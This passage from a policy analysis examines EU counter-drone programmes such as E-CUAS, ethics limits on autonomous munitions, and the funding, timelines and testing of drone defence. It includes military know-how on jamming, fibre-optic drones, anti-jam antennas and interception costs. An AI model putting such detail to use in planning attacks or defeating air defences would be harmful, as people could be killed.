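| flies back, or crashes with its warhead disarmed | nobody, since there is no attack | eligible |
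| continues to a target that the operator selected and approved | a person | eligible |
| attacks any armoured vehicle it finds in an area the operator marked | the software, within human limits | disputed |
| searches for infantry and attacks whomever it finds | the software | excluded on a natural reading |

The armoured vehicle is a disputed case for two reasons. First, it has a crew, so a strike on it will probably hit people, though a developer could argue that the weapon targets equipment. Second, a person who marks out an area has exercised some control, but perhaps too little over the particular attack. The area could be an empty stretch of front line or a town with refugees on the road, and the text of the ban does not distinguish between them.

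Even in the infantry case, a developer could offer a supervised mode alongside the unsupervised one and argue that human control remains *possible* because the operator can always select the supervised mode. The call's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons should block the most obvious version of this argument, but without a definition, much depends on how strictly the ethics experts apply the exclusion. A developer would find it difficult to invoke the exception for defensive countermeasures for a weapon designed to overwhelm air defences.

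The case for more autonomy comes mainly from Ukraine. Dmytro Chumak, an officer in the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says in European Defence Matters that autonomy is an operational necessity. Jamming the operator's link can make a remotely piloted drone useless, and a force short of soldiers cannot provide a pilot for every munition. KSE Institute also says autonomy reduces human workload and increases combat effects, and reports that Ukraine already fields drones with target recognition and strike coordination.

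Santopinto, the IRIS researcher, objects that human control is a weaker requirement than a human decision before each strike. In a swarm attack, even a required decision could become a formality. One person directing ten munitions that arrive within the same minute has six seconds for each, which leaves little time to do more than accept what the software proposes.

Target recognition software may correctly classify a figure as a soldier and still get the decision wrong, because the law of armed conflict protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If the munition has lost its link, no operator can check the decision.

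Jamming is a very strong argument for autonomous navigation and a fairly strong one for letting a munition complete an attack that a person has approved. A civilian may still walk up to the target after the link fails, but artillery crews face the same problem once they have fired a shell. Jamming is a much weaker argument for letting software choose a person to attack, because the operator can often select the target before the link fails, and KSE Institute describes ways to preserve the link, including multi-band modems, satellite connections and directional antennas.

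The hardest case is a mobile target far behind the front, which a munition may find only after it has lost contact with its operator. If a human must still decide whether to attack, some munitions will turn back from real military targets. That is a greater military loss when the target is a mobile missile launcher than when it is a few soldiers on foot. A reasonable compromise might let munitions search for a narrow class of equipment in an area free of civilians, but never for people. The 2025 call allows a consortium to make that distinction but does not require it.

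## Whether the projects keep pace with drone warfare

When the European Commission published the JEY-CUAS call in March 2020, it was mainly worried about consumer drones adapted by attackers. Within a few years, Russia and Ukraine were each using drones by the million. E-CUAS will not finish its prototype until 2028, so its design has to cope with threats nobody had in mind when the work began.

### From adapted hobby drones to fibre-optic cables

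The European Parliament's resolution *Drones and new systems of warfare* (22 January 2026) put Ukraine's output at over 4.5 million drones a year, about 12,000 a day, and Russia's at several million. It also said that drones had caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, and that Russia and China were innovating in cycles of three to six months.

Many of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies into a target using video from the drone's camera. Others are long-range attack drones that follow a programmed route for hundreds of kilometres, often alongside decoys.

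Some of the changes since 2020 make jamming especially difficult. A jammer stops an ordinary first-person-view drone by drowning out the pilot's commands or the video coming back. From 2024, Russian forces increasingly used drones that carry both signals through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone as it flies. These drones have no radio link to detect or jam. However, the cable can snag or break, and the weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. Radar, cameras and microphones can still find these drones, and guns, nets and interceptor drones can still stop them.

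Drones that navigate by camera or finish an attack on their own are also hard to jam, and better antennas can make other drones more resistant. Parliament recommends that European forces adopt controlled reception pattern antennas, which combine signals from several small elements so that reception is very weak in the direction of a jammer. In principle, an antenna with n elements can block n − 1 jammers in different directions. An enemy can use the same antennas, and if each has eight elements, a defender would need at least eight well-separated jammers to be sure of cutting off satellite navigation.

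Jamming is still useful because many drones use ordinary radio links and a jammer doesn't run out of ammunition. But a base with only jammers would be defenceless against a fibre-optic drone, so the mix of sensors and effectors in the E-CUAS call is sensible. The passive radar that Indra worked on in JEY-CUAS should still be useful because it doesn't need the drone to transmit.

Cost is the other big change. A first-person-view drone costs a few hundred euros and a long-range attack drone tens of thousands, while a single Patriot interceptor costs several million. Few defenders would choose to fire Patriots at cheap drones, but even a €500,000 missile that hits four times out of five would cost an average of €625,000 per drone destroyed. If the attacker pays €30,000 per drone, a raid of 100 drones would cost €3 million to launch and €62.5 million to stop. Stopping it with interceptor drones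 that cost €5,000 and hit half the time would cost €1 million.

An expensive interception can be worthwhile if it saves a power station, but a country can't afford one every night. Parliament called the present cost of interceptions "unsustainably high" and asked for cheaper methods, including lasers, electronic warfare and AI-guided interceptors. It also wants more production of existing anti-aircraft systems, which it considers the most cost-efficient method in Ukraine so far.

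Since 2025, the problem has also reached EU airspace. Parliament condemned Russian drone incursions into Poland, Romania and the Baltic states, and listed disruption by drones of unknown origin at airports and military bases in Denmark, Norway, Germany and Belgium. A defender near a working airport can't jam or shoot as freely as a soldier at the front. The defender may also get very little warning, because sensors along a border don't help against a drone that takes off a few kilometres from its target. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks inside Russia, and Parliament wants civil defence planners to prepare for this kind of operation.

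### Eight years to a prototype

| Date | Step | Months since the first call |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Commission publishes the JEY-CUAS call | 0 |
| April 2024 | JEY-CUAS holds its final demonstration | 49 |
| May 2024 | Commission selects E-CUAS | 50 |
| September 2025 | E-CUAS starts | 66 |
| May 2028 | E-CUAS is due to end | 98 |

If Parliament's estimate of the innovation cycle is right, Russia and China will complete 16 to 32 cycles in those 98 months. Almost 17 months passed between the JEY-CUAS demonstration and the start of E-CUAS, enough for two to five cycles. The Commission had already chosen E-CUAS by May 2024, so engineering difficulty doesn't explain that gap.

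Soldiers will not have the system in May 2028, because governments will still have to negotiate contracts, and manufacturers will have to build the equipment while armies train crews. If this takes two years, which is only an assumption, the first units will arrive in mid-2030. Parliament warned that lengthy certification, procurement and testing could make EU equipment obsolete before anyone deploys it.

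E-CUAS is somewhat more current than one would expect from its schedule, because the Commission rewrote the requirements in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and added swarms and loitering munitions. The parts of the system age at different speeds. A jammer's signal patterns or a library of known drones may be out of date within months, while a good radar can last for many years. A 2028 prototype could still be useful in 2032 if the consortium can easily update the software and swap effectors, but it will probably be obsolete soon if each change requires redesigning the whole system.

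### The leaked review

*Only a third of EU counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030* (Euronews, 2026) describes a confidential EU report from October 2026 on counter-drone work more broadly. Spending in 2025 rose to six times its previous level, but the report forecasts that only one programme in three will deliver by 2030. It attributes this to fragmented procurement and an industry that struggles to keep up with the technology.

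*В ЕС признали отставание оборонной промышленности от развития дронов* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story by the Russian news site Lenta.ru, attributes the report to the European Defence Agency, the EU body that helps governments plan and develop military equipment together. It describes the programmes as those of EU countries and says these countries plan to spend €18.9 billion on drone technology between 2024 and 2029. The account is second-hand and comes from a country at war with Ukraine, so its details call for some caution.

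The one-third figure is easy to misread because Euronews also describes it as the share of systems "on track", which is different from the share that will deliver by 2030. A programme due to deliver in 2032 can be on schedule and still miss 2030. If investment really grew sixfold in a year, many of the programmes are probably new, and a low share by 2030 would partly reflect how recently they began. That is a different problem from mismanagement, but it doesn't help a government that needs protection sooner.

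The finding doesn't show how well E-CUAS is doing either. There is no public list of the programmes, and E-CUAS could finish its prototype on time without delivering any equipment to an army.

Fragmentation is easier to fix than the other cause, and governments have taken a first step. On 17 November 2026, defence ministers endorsed layered drone protection for critical infrastructure and military units as one of eight areas for joint work, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). The review they approved recommends that countries consider cooperating while still planning a capability, before each has settled its own requirements. Different national requirements often lead to different versions of the same product.

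### The dispute over the 2026 programme

The Commission adopted the EDF's 2026 work programme in December 2025, after months of drone incursions. Philip Butterworth-Hayes, in *European Defence Fund research grant amounts announced*, complained that it had almost nothing new for counter-drone work. He found €20 million out of about €1 billion for advanced sensors, likely to go to one proposal, and no mention of directed energy or other ways to stop a drone. The sensor money isn't only for drones, because the topic he quotes also covers detecting hypersonic missiles.

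His complaint concerns the text as first announced. The European Commission issued files for the work programme and the call topics on 4 February 2026 and amended both on 30 April, according to its *EDF Work Programme 2026* (2025), so the complaint doesn't establish what companies could apply for by the spring. The 2026 topics do include the €30 million swarm contest, but its purpose is to find threats to soldiers, and it doesn't fund ways to shoot drones down.

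If the final version has the same gap, it will be partly defensible. E-CUAS runs until 2028, and a second complete counter-drone system would duplicate much of its work before anyone had tested the first. That argument is much weaker for effectors, because a small consortium could develop a cheap interceptor drone separately and connect it to E-CUAS later. Under the Fund's usual timetable, a topic left out of the 2026 calls and included in the 2027 ones won't lead to a signed grant until late 2028, after E-CUAS is due to end.

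### Research money and buying money

The usual reply to complaints about speed is that the EDF develops technology for the long term, while other instruments help governments buy equipment. The European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025) puts funding for drones and counter-drone systems through the EDF and its precursor at close to €1 billion, but this includes work on friendly drones. The €13.5 million for JEY-CUAS and the likely €43 million for E-CUAS together make up only about 6% of that total.

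The largest sum for buying equipment comes from SAFE (Security Action for Europe), a €150 billion programme of EU loans for defence purchases. Dinka Dinkova, a Commission official, told a parliamentary hearing on 3 June 2026 that nearly €7 billion of the projects submitted under SAFE were for drones and counter-drone systems, according to Gessant's *28 countries taking part in drone coalition*. That is about seven times the EDF figure. However, the submitted projects are still some way from delivery, and governments must repay the loans.

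DECODER, a joint project on drones and counter-drone systems, falls between research and purchasing. It is one of five European Defence Projects of Common Interest, large industrial projects that the Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026) lists in a decision of 28 September. Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) reports 17 to 28 participants in each.

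Approval makes DECODER eligible for EU money but doesn't provide funding. Unmanned Airspace's *European Commission EDPCI C-UAS projects will be worth EUR3.5 billion* (2026) puts the planned investment at €3.5–5 billion by 2033 and describes it as counter-drone spending, although the project area also includes drones. The European Defence Industry Programme, a separate EU scheme, has set aside €325 million for all five projects. An equal share would give DECODER €65 million, less than 2% of its planned cost. The EU money is for initial deployment and may lead to more from a planned European Competitiveness Fund, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026). For now, governments and companies have to provide almost all the rest.

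The European Drone Defence Initiative, which the Commission proposed in its defence roadmap for 2030, provides a common framework for these efforts. Governments work on drone defence through a coalition that had 28 members in June 2026. Companies have their own forum, the EU-Ukraine Drone Alliance, which brings together manufacturers, start-ups and military users. The European Commission's *Call for Founding Members of the EU-Ukraine Drone Alliance* (2026) invited companies to apply in May to become founding members, who would form the alliance's first board.

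At the Alliance's first meeting, Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, asked for design cycles measured in weeks. That is realistic for a software update or a small change to an interceptor drone, but a company can wait a year or more between applying for EDF funding and starting work.

The division of labour between these instruments is reasonable in principle, but its weak point is the transition from one to the next. A government can use a SAFE loan to buy an existing counter-drone system, and by the time E-CUAS is ready, it may have little money left or be tied to another supplier's software. Buying now is still the right choice for a country with drones over its airports. Governments could make it easier to adopt E-CUAS later by requiring today's suppliers to use interfaces compatible with it.

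### How Ukrainian companies can take part

The Fund's rules have long allowed a consortium to cooperate with companies outside the EU and associated countries, provided the Fund doesn't pay those companies' costs. In May 2025, the European Commission announced in *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps* (2025) that Ukrainian defence companies could be "associated to EDF projects" for the first time. One of the projects selected in that round, on small AI-driven drones, has Ukraine in its name. But "associated" could mean anything from giving unpaid advice to receiving a full share of the grant.

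The December 2025 amendment to the EDF Regulation went further by giving Ukraine the same status as Norway, so Ukrainian companies can now be full members of a consortium. A Ukrainian company could, for example, apply with a Polish and a Finnish one. The ownership rules still apply, so a Ukrainian start-up controlled by an American investor would need security guarantees approved by the Ukrainian government.

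This came too late for the original E-CUAS consortium, whose members all come from EU countries or Norway. The members can still learn from Ukrainian companies through unpaid cooperation. For new projects, the timetable may deter the companies with the most to offer. A Ukrainian company that applied in 2026 will probably wait until 2027 for a decision, and with a product cycle of three to six months, it may have replaced its product several times by then.

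Much of the cooperation is therefore likely to happen outside the Fund. In the EEAS's *Informal Meeting of EU Ministers of Defence*, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, counted more than 120 partnerships between Ukrainian and European companies. These partnerships can start as soon as the companies agree on terms.

### What a slower project can offer

Speed also has drawbacks. Suppose five countries each buy a different C2 system and want it to work with the same 20 types of sensor and effector. If every connection needs its own software, engineers have to write and maintain 100 links. With a common standard, each product needs only one link, for a total of 25. Adding a new interceptor drone then takes one more link instead of five. A common standard also makes it easier for neighbouring countries to pass on a track when a drone crosses the border.

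A single company has little reason to create such a standard, especially if doing so would make it easier for its customers to switch to a competitor. A consortium with Leonardo, other manufacturers and several defence ministries is much better placed to do so. Companies and governments settle these questions partly in the meetings that slow down a multinational project.

Qualification also matters more in EU airspace than on the front line. A Ukrainian unit under attack can reasonably accept an interceptor that sometimes goes astray over an empty field, but the same failure over Copenhagen airport could kill people. The evidence takes time to collect, because testers need about 300 trials without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen in fewer than 1% of engagements. If they repeated every trial after each quarterly update, they might never finish.

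Testers can avoid much of this work by testing the parts that change quickly separately from those that don't. They can run a new recognition program on recorded sensor data overnight, and save flight trials for changes that affect how an effector behaves in the air. Governments could also accept different levels of evidence for different places. Parliament suggested letting armed forces meet urgent needs with systems that are not yet fully certified, with evaluation under controlled conditions. A remote military base would be a more suitable place to start than a city centre.

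This would let E-CUAS move quickly except where it needs to be slow. Before 2028, the supporting countries could check whether it works by giving the consortium a Ukrainian interceptor drone that did not exist when E-CUAS began and timing how long it takes to connect and test it. A few weeks would suggest that the system can keep up with the threat, but common standards and thorough testing would not make up for a delay of a year.
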